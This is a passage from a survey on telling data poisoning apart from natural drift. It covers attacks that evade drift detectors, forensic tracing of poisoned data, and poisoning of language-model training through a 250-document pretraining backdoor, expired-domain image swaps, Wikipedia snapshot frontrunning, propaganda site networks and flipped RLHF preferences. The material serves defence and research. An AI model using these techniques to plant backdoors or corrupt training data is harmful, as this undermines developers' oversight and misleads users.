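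Kloft and Laskov analysed a second limit, on false alarms. As the centre moves, the detector starts to reject honest points, and an operator who sees too many rejections can step in. Tests with real web traffic and attacks confirmed the theoretical limits.

### Changes that cancel out

A slow change adds up over time, but Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, describe changes that leave no difference between the two windows a detector compares, whenever it compares them.

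Suppose data at time t comes from distribution P with probability f(t) and otherwise from distribution Q. The data drifts whenever f changes, but a detector that pools the data in each window can measure only the average of f over that window. If the two windows in every pair it compares have the same average, the detector cannot detect the drift, even with unlimited data.

The changes a detector misses depend on the two windows it compares. If both have length l and slide forward together, it misses any pattern that repeats with period l. If the reference window is fixed, it misses such a pattern only if the pattern's average also matches the reference. If the reference window keeps growing, it can miss only changes that end before the first comparison.

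In the ten-class example, suppose a monitor compares the latest four rounds with the four before them, and the attackers send their hundred false Bs every fourth round. When the attack begins, the newer window has 4,090 Bs and the older one has 4,000, a difference with a z-score of only 1.1. Once both windows fall within the attack, each contains one poisoned round, so their counts of B match.

Hinder and colleagues tested their theory on artificial streams of 1,000 points, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. On a repeating stream, the detector with two sliding windows almost always missed the drift, and its smallest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.39 in the middle 80 percent of runs. A detector with a growing reference had p-values close to zero on the same stream. The results matched the theory in all but one case.

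One remedy is to run several detectors with different windows, so that a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Another is to look for changes within a single window instead of comparing two. The researchers did not simulate an attacker who poisons a model, and they caution that these hidden changes may be numerically unstable.

They also used the effect to distinguish leaks from ordinary weekend changes in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows, the detector flagged weekends, but with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak. Matching the window to a natural cycle prevents false alarms, but it also hides any attack that follows the same cycle.

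### Separating false concepts from real ones

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a detector that follows real drift and ignores false drift. A coherent group of poisoned examples, which they call a false concept, can set off a false alarm. If it arrives during real drift, it can also pull the model in the opposite direction and cancel the adaptation. Scattered poisoned examples don't usually cause a false alarm, but they can make a model adapt too little or too much to a real change.

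Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the examples it receives. If x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed features and label, the error for one example is

R = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ (yₖ − ỹₖ)²)

The program averages this error over small batches of 25 to 100 examples and fits a straight line to the recent averages. It then applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps predict another. If the earlier trend no longer helps predict the next one, the program flags drift.

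The network would also learn from poisoned data, so Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. A robust gradient reduces the influence of examples with extreme losses during training. A robust energy function includes a noise model and switches off inputs that seem to be noise rather than clean data.

They tested the detector on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples, half of them artificial. They either flipped 5 to 25 percent of the labels or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. They also tested five existing detectors, including EDDM, against the same attacks. The new detector ranked first on every stream in both tests. With enough false concepts, the classifiers using the existing detectors did worse than random guessing.

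To measure robustness, the paper defines a relative loss

RLR = (M₀ − M_l) / M₀

where M₀ is performance on clean data and M_l is performance at poisoning level l. If accuracy falls from 90 to 72 percent, the loss is 0.2. Lower values should therefore be better, but the paper's tables treat higher values as better. The formula for combining the five levels also divides by five after taking a weighted average, so it can never give more than 0.2, yet the tables contain values up to 0.95. The scores must come from some other calculation. They can support the ranking of the detectors, which the accuracy results also support, but not a statement about how much accuracy each one lost.

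With that caution, the scores suggest what each protection contributes. The next table shows their averages over the 12 streams, including runs in which only some examples had labels.

| Version of the detector | Scattered poison | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust gradient only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Robust energy function only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

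The gradient helped more against scattered poison, which tends to produce extreme losses, while the energy function helped more against false concepts, probably because it can treat a whole group of examples as noise.

To classify a change as false, the detector needs an assumption about how attacks differ from drift. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes more common as the stream continues, while attacks come and go and make up only a small part of the data. Their experiments fit this assumption, since even a hundred false concepts add up to only 25,000 examples, or 2.5 percent of the shortest streams.

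If an attacker kept sending the same false concept until it filled much of the stream, the attack would look like real drift, while a rare disease that appears in short, small outbreaks would look like an attack. The experiments measured the classifier's accuracy, not how often the detector dismissed a small but genuine change, so they don't show how serious the second problem is.

### Poison that gets in because it looks new

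Some companies use drift detectors to choose which examples to train on next. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked two such detectors, CADE and Transcendent, and the malware classifiers they support.

CADE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs them. Training places files of the same class close together and files of different classes far apart. If d is a new file's distance from the centre of a class and d̃ is the median distance for that class's training files, the file's score for the class is

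|d − d̃| / (b × d̃)

where b is a constant. CADE keeps the lower of the file's scores for malware and harmless software, so a file counts as drifted only if it fits neither class.

Transcendent calculates a credibility and a confidence for each new file and multiplies the two. A low result indicates drift. Credibility is the fraction of training files in the predicted class that are at least as unusual for that class as the new file. Confidence is 1 minus the highest such fraction for any other class. With two classes, a file with a credibility of 0.6 and a fraction of 0.1 for the other class would score 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

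In most of the simulations, analysts examined the 500 most drifted files from a later month, about 8 percent of the Windows programs or 12 percent of the Android apps. The company also retrained its models on the most drifted files it had received. Choosing files this way is a sensible use of the analysts' time, because the old classifier is most likely to be wrong about them, but it also means that a file can get into the training set just by looking unusual.

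An attacker can exploit this with a clean-label backdoor. They submit harmless programs that contain an unusual pattern (the trigger) and later add the same pattern to malware. The attack succeeds only if the malware passes as harmless and stays out of the 500 most drifted files, where an analyst would catch it.

Against the classifier alone, the benefit of poisoning depended on how much the files were changed. With the smallest changes to Android apps, 71 to 72 percent of the malware passed as harmless before poisoning, and about 87 to 88 percent passed after the company trained on 4,000 poisoned apps. The largest changes to Windows programs already fooled the clean classifier 96 to 100 percent of the time, so poisoning could barely raise that rate.

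The attacks were often less effective against the classifier and detector together, and adding more poisoned files could weaken them further. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which has to reconstruct every poisoned file accurately but has limited room near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore moves files with the pattern further out, where CADE is more likely to flag them. In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of these files from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. The distance did not increase with a larger autoencoder, which had more room.

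Larger changes to the malware could also backfire against CADE, even without poisoning. They made the classifier more certain that a file was harmless, but also made the file unlike anything in the training set. The same changes could succeed against Transcendent, which in this study measured a file's distance from the boundary between the classes. A file can be far from the centre of the harmless class but still well on the harmless side of the boundary.

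To isolate the effect of poison, Yang and colleagues assumed that every file the company added to its training set came from the attacker. In a real attack, some of the added files would instead be ones that had drifted naturally, and the attacker would probably get more files added in a month when little else had changed.

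## Investigating the cause of an alarm

An alarm shows where the data changed but not why. To find the cause, the company can hold back the suspect data, check its own software for faults, look for the same change in independent sources, have experts relabel a sample, and compare models trained with and without the suspect data. This order puts the steps that take little effort and can be undone first.

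The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, includes a shorter procedure for poisoned training data. A program scans for unusual labels or a shift in the distribution, then a person reviews its scores and decides how likely poisoning is. No step rules out natural drift or a software fault. The framework has a more careful procedure for false tags on the items that a language model looks up. The team temporarily takes an item with suspect tags out of the search index, and a reviewer then removes, revises or approves the tags.

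The company in the ten-class example could quarantine its hundred suspect Bs in a similar way. It would store them with their sources, arrival times and software versions, and train on the other 9,900 examples in the meantime. The company can do this before it knows the cause of the alarm. Quarantine limits the damage and preserves evidence that deletion would destroy, but it can't protect the model from poison the alarm missed.

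### Faults in the pipeline

A fault can look like an attack. For example, an app update that preselects B on the labelling screen could produce a hundred false B labels. If everyone who installed the update began sending more B labels, a fault would be the likely explanation.

In larger systems, a fault can affect data several steps later. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping which quantities depend on which others. Its example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and sends them offers. One view of the map shows the main steps, from customer data to predictions to decisions. Other views show the components inside each step and the outside influences on customers, such as a service outage.

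Suppose customers' recorded activity falls. If the mix of customer ages has changed but P(activity | age) has not, the new mix explains the drop. If the mix is stable and P(activity | age) has changed, something else caused the drop, perhaps a failed calculation. An algorithm can estimate how much each distribution contributed by swapping its old and new versions and recalculating the result.

The investigator uses the map to find the subsystem where the shift began, and then the component that failed. If no component failed, the investigator checks whether a known outside change explains the shift. The investigator may conclude that the cause cannot be determined.

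Leest and colleagues propose the maps without testing them in experiments, and do not consider an attacker. A participant's false labels would enter at the start of the pipeline, so a search for internal faults should find nothing. The investigation would then probably end in "cannot determine", or in the wrong explanation if the attack coincided with a real event.

A fault and a real change can also happen together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each affects a model. In its example, a music service's records show less listening. Customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. Or a program may have failed to match listening records to accounts and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

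The method recreates both changes in older data with known labels. To recreate the fault, it replaces listening figures with zeros at the rate at which matching now fails. To recreate the change in customers, it gives each old example a weight of

P_new(A) / P_old(A)

where A stands for features that the fault did not affect. The company then runs its model on the altered data and compares the predictions with the known labels. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would help.

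The researchers tested this on real datasets from which they had removed some values. The table shows the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. TableShift is a collection of 12 datasets.

| Changes recreated | TableShift | Music customers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Population only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
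| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Recreating both changes gave the best estimates here, though not for every measure of performance. In one week of a simulated 12 weeks of monitoring at the music service, a fault affected many customers' records, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. The size of an alarm is therefore a poor guide to how much a fault harms the model.

These experiments assumed that the company had already identified each fault correctly. The method measures the effect of a known fault and does not diagnose an unknown one. It also does not cover label errors or attacks, so it could not explain the hundred false Bs.

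If the company finds no fault, drift and poisoning both become more likely, but their odds relative to each other don't change. Finding a fault doesn't rule out an attack, because an intruder may have caused the fault.

### The same change in independent sources

A real change usually shows up in data that an attacker does not control. If condition B were spreading, the other 198 participants should also report more of it, and pharmacies might sell more of the drugs that treat it. In the VirusTotal case, an antivirus vendor could have checked whether the ransomware was appearing on its customers' computers.

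Agreement between sources favours natural drift, but only if the sources are independent. Two websites that copy the same page count as one source, and so do a hundred accounts with one owner. An attacker can also wait for a real outbreak and add poisoned examples to the data about it.

A lack of agreement is weaker evidence of an attack. When the company starts to receive data from the two specialist clinics, B does not rise anywhere else, because the disease has not become more common. A professional register or a phone call could confirm that the clinics exist and specialise in B, but not that they sent the data, because someone may have stolen their accounts.

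### Relabelling a sample

Checking labels can separate the clinics from the attackers, even though all four participants sent 50 Bs. Suppose an expert inspects 10 of each participant's 50 examples, chosen at random, without seeing the claimed labels. If honest participants mislabel 5 percent of their examples, the chance of three or more wrong labels among the ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 1.2 percent

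Each clinic will usually have no wrong labels or one. Each attacker will have ten.

This also removes most of the false alarms that arise because so few participants are attackers. In the earlier example, a check flagged an average of 1.9 attackers and 9.9 honest participants. Relabelling ten examples from each flagged participant would take about 120 labels, instead of 10,000 for the whole batch. An average of only 0.1 honest participants would have three or more wrong labels. If all the attackers' labels were wrong, about 94 percent of the participants with three or more wrong labels would be attackers.

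An attacker who sends 45 honest examples and five false Bs is harder to catch. A random sample of ten would include three or more wrong labels only about 15 percent of the time. But the attacker sends only about ten Bs, so inspecting all of them would reveal the five false ones. The sample should therefore come mainly from the class that raised the alarm.

Wrong labels are evidence against natural drift, but they do not prove that anyone poisoned the data deliberately, since honest annotators may have misread their instructions. The expert can be wrong too. A general practitioner might reject a rare form of B that a specialist would recognise, and an expert who still followed the old labelling rules after they changed would mark correct labels as errors.

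Relabelling fails against clean-label poisoning. If an attacker submits 50 subtly altered pictures of B, all labelled B, the expert will find no wrong labels, whether checking ten pictures or all 50. An honest participant would average two or three mistakes in 50, so the attacker would look more reliable than most. Examining the inputs sometimes helps. At VirusTotal, running the files would have shown that most of them did not work. But the changes to a picture may be too small for anyone to see.

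### Training with and without the suspect data

Retraining without one source can show whether its data makes the model less accurate. It can also test a more specific suspicion, such as whether the hundred Bs make the model mistake Cs for Bs. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models by chance, so the comparison has to control for this. *TraceGuard* (2026) uses the same settings for each model and matching random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, and repeats each comparison with three seeds.

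A model may also change because it has less data. The company could therefore train one model on the whole batch, one without the hundred suspect examples, and one without a hundred randomly chosen examples. If the error stops only when the suspect examples are removed, they probably caused it, which favours poisoning or honest mislabelling. If removing them makes the model worse on recent, independently labelled data, they were probably useful, which favours natural drift.

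The result depends on what the test data contains. Removing the clinics' data will seem harmless if the test data has no examples of the rare form of B, and removing a backdoor will seem to make no difference if none of the test examples contain its trigger.

If the error persists after the suspect data is removed, that data may still have been poisoned, because other poisoned examples may remain in the training set. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1 percent of the training data in most of the image experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. Retraining without 80 percent of the manipulated examples was not enough to undo the harm, even though the remaining ones made up only 0.2 percent of the original data.

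### Tracing an error back to training data

Sometimes the company discovers an attack only after the model has made a damaging mistake. Investigators then have an input on which the poison is known to work, which the earlier checks lacked. *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) uses this input to search for the training examples responsible.

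Their program first estimates how the model's last layer would change if the model had not learned from each training example. K-means uses these estimates to split the examples into two clusters. The program then fine-tunes the model to forget one cluster and checks how strongly it still gives the wrong answer. Let x be the misclassified input, y the wrong answer, F the original model and F⁻ the model after forgetting. The program treats the cluster as innocent if

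ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

where the loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in y. It discards innocent clusters and splits the remaining data again, until it can discard nothing more.

In a backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the model's loss for the wrong answer was 0.09 at first, which corresponds to roughly 91 percent confidence in that answer. The loss fell to 0.02 (roughly 98 percent confidence) after unlearning a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 (roughly 0.1 percent) after unlearning a poisoned one.

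Shan and colleagues tested the program against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, including three clean-label attacks that relabelling would miss. At least 98.4 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poison. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Disguising the poison usually weakened the attack more than it weakened the search. In one test, adding 10,000 decoy examples lowered the program's precision from 99.8 to 94.1 percent but cut the attack's success rate from 99.8 to 21 percent.

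The program can also check whether poison caused a mistake. If it can't clear either cluster in the first round, it reports that the cause was something else. In the tests, it never attributed ordinary errors, or errors caused by altering an input after training, to poison. However, the ordinary errors were selected at random, and the tests did not include a group of honest annotators who had all mislabelled Cs as Bs. The program would probably identify their examples just as it identifies an attacker's.

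The method needs the model, its training procedure, all the training data and the exact input on which the model failed. *Delta-Influence* (2024) can also work from a single affected input. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a result. Shan and colleagues had found a standard influence function much less reliable, with precision and recall below 69 percent on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it had not finished running after 15 days.

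Shan and colleagues' program can flag many clean images when some classes are much larger than others. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested it on 20,431 images with such uneven classes in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. The attacker targeted one of the larger classes and poisoned 10 percent of the images. The program found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9 percent of the clean ones, or about 3,500, so only about 37 percent of the flagged images were poisoned.

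### Separating attackers from specialist clients

Jia and colleagues designed their own method, FLForensics, for federated learning, where the server cannot see the training data. During training, the server regularly saves the global model and every client's update. After a failure, it calculates how much each client pushed the model towards the mistake. If Gₜ is the global model saved in round t, Uᵢₜ is client i's update and ηₜ is the learning rate, the client's score is

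sᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; Gₜ) · Uᵢₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the wrong answer y less likely, so a client whose updates point the other way gets a high score.

Honest clients with many examples of class y can also have high scores, because their updates make the model more likely to predict y for any input. The server therefore also calculates a score, s′, for an unrelated input, such as an image of random noise. A specialist clinic should have high scores for both inputs, and most other honest clients should have low scores for both. An attacker with a backdoor should have a high score only for the input that failed.

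The program groups clients with similar scores and selects the groups whose average s is positive. It then flags each selected group whose ratio of s′ to s is no higher than the ratio for all the selected groups together.

In their main tests, Jia and colleagues made 20 percent of clients malicious and ran three attacks on each of five datasets. The method classified 95 to 100 percent of clients correctly. In a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 10 of 80 honest clients when it used s alone and none when it used both scores. When clients' data was more uneven, it missed 3 of 20 attackers but still flagged no honest clients. It missed 35 percent of attackers when they poisoned a random fifth of the rounds, but their backdoor then worked only 20 percent of the time.

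The rule can flag honest clients even when nobody attacked. At least one group must have a ratio no higher than the overall ratio, so the program will flag someone whenever any group has a positive average score. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest first checking whether the two inputs produce clearly different scores. In a test with 50 mistakes caused by an attack and 50 other mistakes, this check correctly identified 96 percent of the first kind and 98 percent of the second.

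FLForensics does not work against attacks that reduce overall accuracy, because they target no particular input. It would probably also struggle with the two attackers in the ten-class example. Someone who labels everything B pushes the model to answer B for any input, just as a B-only clinic does.

The method needs saved models and individual updates, which took up about 15 gigabytes for 100 clients and 150 saved rounds on CIFAR-10. Secure aggregation would hide those updates. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that developers of code-completion models do not keep comparable records, so this kind of tracing doesn't work for those models.

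### Choosing a response under uncertainty

The company may have to act before it knows the cause. Let p be the probability that the data is poisoned, H the harm from training on poison, and L the loss from discarding honest data. Removing the data costs less on average than accepting it if

pH > (1 − p)L

Suppose, as before, that B-only clinics are ten times as common as attackers who send only Bs, so p is 1/11. If H is 20 and L is 1, the expected loss is 1.8 from accepting the data and 0.9 from removing it, so removal is better even though the participant is probably honest.

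Waiting may be better still. If a week in quarantine adds a loss of 0.1 and relabelling would settle the question, the company should wait. But waiting does more harm when the world changes quickly, as at the start of a pandemic. It also helps little if the company suspects clean-label poison and has no further test to run.

Giving the data less weight seems like a compromise. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, choose the weights by comparing each source with a small trusted set. The discrepancy dᵢ of source i is the largest difference, over all the models that the algorithm could choose, between a model's average loss on that source and on the trusted set. If the source has mᵢ examples, the algorithm chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

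Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σᵢ wᵢ² / mᵢ)

The left-hand term favours sources that resemble the trusted set, and the right-hand term favours using as much data as possible. A very large λ weights sources only by size, while a λ near zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the trusted set. In the paper's experiments, intermediate values of λ gave better results than training on all the data or on the trusted set alone.

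The discrepancy does not distinguish a corrupt source from an honest but unusual one. A model that always predicts B makes no mistakes on a B-only clinic's data, but it is wrong on 90 percent of a balanced trusted set. If the loss is the error rate, the clinic's discrepancy is therefore at least 0.9. The same model matches every label from an attacker who falsely labels everything B, so the attacker's discrepancy is at least 0.9 too. The algorithm would give both sources very little weight unless λ was large.

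Giving suspect data less weight works best when the harm is proportional to the amount of poison. Khan and Abusaqer's results with only 5 percent poison suggest that a backdoor may work almost as well at half weight. The company would then lose some of the benefit of honest data without gaining much protection.

Removal protects the model only if the company finds nearly all the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that methods for erasing poison from a trained model quickly become less effective when developers have identified less than 80 percent of it. Goel and colleagues found one partial exception, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most linked to the known poison. It removed a backdoor when developers had identified only 10 percent of the poisoned examples, but it lowered overall accuracy and failed completely when the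 attack had made the model confuse two classes.

Removing clients entirely can help even when a few malicious ones remain. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, FLForensics missed 2 of 20 malicious clients. Retraining without the clients it had flagged still reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4 to 5.6 percent, and accuracy rose from 81.9 to 82.8 percent.

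## Web-scale and language-model training data

Most of the checks described so far need labels to count and named participants to compare, but the text used to train a large language model usually has neither. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions of web pages that nobody has sorted into classes. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. At each stage, a monitor needs substitutes for classes and participants.

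| Training data | Substitute for class | Substitute for participant |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Topic, language or subject area | Web domain or user account |
| Images with captions | Words in the caption | Web domain that hosts the image |
| Instructions with answers | Type of task | Uploader or contractor |
| Human ratings | Preferred answer, within a topic | Annotator or user |

These substitutes are less precise than the originals. A program has to estimate each page's topic, and the number of topics it uses affects every test. A web domain is a poor substitute for a participant if millions of people write on one site, or if one organisation runs hundreds of sites.

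Ownership records can help with the second problem. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched FineWeb, a large collection of crawled web text, against a database of state-controlled news outlets and found 118 million of their articles. State media made up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur. A concentration test would flag that share, but it could be high because few other outlets publish in Uyghur.

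### A backdoor from 250 documents

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) reported that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously described the size of an attack by that percentage, which made attacks on large models look impractical. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each setting three times, for 72 models in total.

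Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary public document, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was supposed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

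The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

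These backdoors were simple, and later training weakened them. Further pretraining on clean text slowly lowered the success rate of a similar German backdoor in another model. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the rate to below 30 percent. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a pretraining backdoor would survive the full training of a commercial chatbot, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. They also added the poisoned documents themselves, so the experiment did not measure how hard it would be for an outsider to get them into the data.

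### Why topic counts would miss it

Suppose that the largest model's 260 billion tokens came from 260 million documents, and that a program sorted these into 1,000 equally common topics. Each topic would have 260,000 documents. If k poisoned documents all fell into a topic that normally has m documents, the test on class shares would give approximately

z = k / √m

With 250 poisoned documents, z is 0.49. The Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 topics is about 4.1, so the test would have almost no chance of detecting the attack. Even for the smallest model, with 12,000 documents per topic, z is 2.3. The poisoned documents in the experiment also would not have fallen into one topic, because their opening passages came from randomly chosen documents.

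Finer topics would in principle make the poison easier to detect. With about 110,000 topics, z would barely exceed the corrected threshold of about 5 if all the poison were in one topic. But this assumes topic shares vary only by chance. If public interest in one of the original 1,000 topics rose by 1 percent between two crawls, that topic would gain 2,600 documents, ten times the amount of poison.

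Checking the documents themselves might work better, since pages that end in random tokens are unusual. Souly and colleagues note that such filters can produce false positives because real data contains many anomalies. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents and 0.1 percent of clean ones would flag about 260,000 documents, about one in a thousand of them poisoned. Fluent poisoned text, such as an English page that continues in German, might not stand out.

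Poisoning would be much easier to detect if a careless attacker concentrated the documents in one source. Suppose one web domain supplied 300 documents, including all 250 poisoned ones. The filter would flag an average of 0.3 documents from that domain by chance, so 250 flagged documents would be conclusive even after a correction for millions of domains. If the attacker instead put one document on each of 250 domains, this evidence would disappear, because a 100-page domain with no poisoned pages has at least one flagged page about 10 percent of the time.

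Domains are also the wrong unit on large platforms. Someone who posted 250 documents on a forum with millions of pages would barely affect the forum's outlier rate. The monitor would need to group pages by the account that wrote them, and a crawl may not record that.

### Buying old domains and editing before a snapshot

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that an outsider could use to poison a dataset. The first, split-view poisoning, exploits image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

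The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say in joint guidance that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Both figures come from Carlini and colleagues, who found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of each dataset they examined. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, 0.01 percent is about 40,000 images.

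Carlini and colleagues showed that replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M can be enough to poison a model that matches images with text. They made the replacements in their own copy of the dataset, choosing images on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The attack made a model trained on that copy misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time. They left the captions unchanged, so counts of caption words would have stayed the same.

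Checking each image against a cryptographic hash of the original would detect the replacement, but it would also reject harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners had resized, re-encoded or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million, so the check would have discarded 62 percent of the images still online.

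Source records narrow the search considerably. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had a new owner and changed images. In the same dataset, among domains with more than ten images, a comparison that ignored small visual changes found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had re-encoded the images. The team found no malicious changes in the domains it checked in LAION-400M either.

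The second attack, frontrunning, needs control of a page for only a few minutes. Many training sets use snapshots of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when Wikipedia will copy an article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and insert false text just before then. Editors may soon remove the text from the live page, but it remains in the snapshot.

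Carlini and colleagues compared these predictions with how long editors took to undo past edits, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. The joint guidance repeats this figure. The estimate does not account for limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts, which would make an attack on that scale unlikely. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

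Someone who has only one snapshot of Wikipedia cannot tell whether its content changed abruptly, which would suggest an attack, but the edit history shows when each edit was made. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot back and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that extending the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. Wikipedia could also copy articles into the snapshot in random order. Neither measure would stop a subtle edit that editors accept as valid.

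### When many websites agree

A general web crawl has no original version to compare with and no editors to undo changes. For this case, the joint guidance advises developers to rely on agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. Carlini and colleagues, whom the guidance cites, suggested this only as a possibility and left the details to future work.

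Coordinated websites can fake this agreement. The Pravda network, formerly Portal Kombat, is a group of sites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how a multilingual model's developers filtered its training data, a French government agency had identified more than 190 of these sites by February 2024. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* puts the network's output at over 3 million articles a year. A rule that required 20 websites to agree would accept anything the network published on 20 of its sites and reject a true local story that appeared on only two sites.

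A better rule would count origins instead of websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* explains that the Pravda sites mostly republish material from elsewhere. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR, which found that 80 percent of the sources on the network's German site were Telegram channels. If 190 sites copy five channels, there are at most five independent sources. A program can easily group exact copies, but translations and rewritten versions are harder to trace. Honest newspapers also print the same agency reports, so copying alone does not show that there is a campaign.

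Separate sites can agree for other reasons too. *TildeOpen LLM* points out that Russian law restricts what people can publish on some subjects, so Russian-language pages about them tend to give the state's view even when different people wrote them. The developers therefore filtered Russian data by topic, which may discard independent writing along with propaganda.

Volunteers can instead poison data through many real accounts with no common owner. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about poisoning AI data that gained 46,000 followers within months. If each follower posted one false page, a monitor searching for shared ownership would find nothing.

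It is much less clear whether such campaigns have changed what models learn in training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy cites a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims a third of the time. But *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found little evidence of deliberate manipulation. It attributes references to the network mainly to a lack of other information on the subject.

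Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so a false answer may come from a page the model has just read. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) studied this in two models. On topics with little mainstream coverage, both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of answers. A requirement that many sources agree would be hardest to meet on these topics.

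### Poisoned human feedback

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce answers that people prefer. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers the most realistic attacker to be an annotator who can reverse these choices but can't change the questions or answers. It shows that an attacker can sometimes get the same result with fewer reversals.

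Counting labels won't reveal poisoned preference data. If the software shows the two answers in random order, annotators choose the first about half the time with or without an attack. An attack can also work by changing very little of the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which poisoning 0.5 percent of the preference data created a backdoor, and another in which reversing 0.3 percent of the choices manipulated models. It adds that most studies demonstrate attacks and few examine detection. In RankPoison, an attack summarised in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), reversed choices made models write noticeably longer answers. Annotators who sincerely preferred long answers could have the same effect.

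Ordinary users can attack feedback too. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the user asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one, so the model itself writes the poison. In the main tests, 200 of 2,000 training examples were poisoned. With a cap of 20 ratings per user, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply that many. Repeated coin-flip prompts might also expose the attacker, although the researchers tried several wordings.

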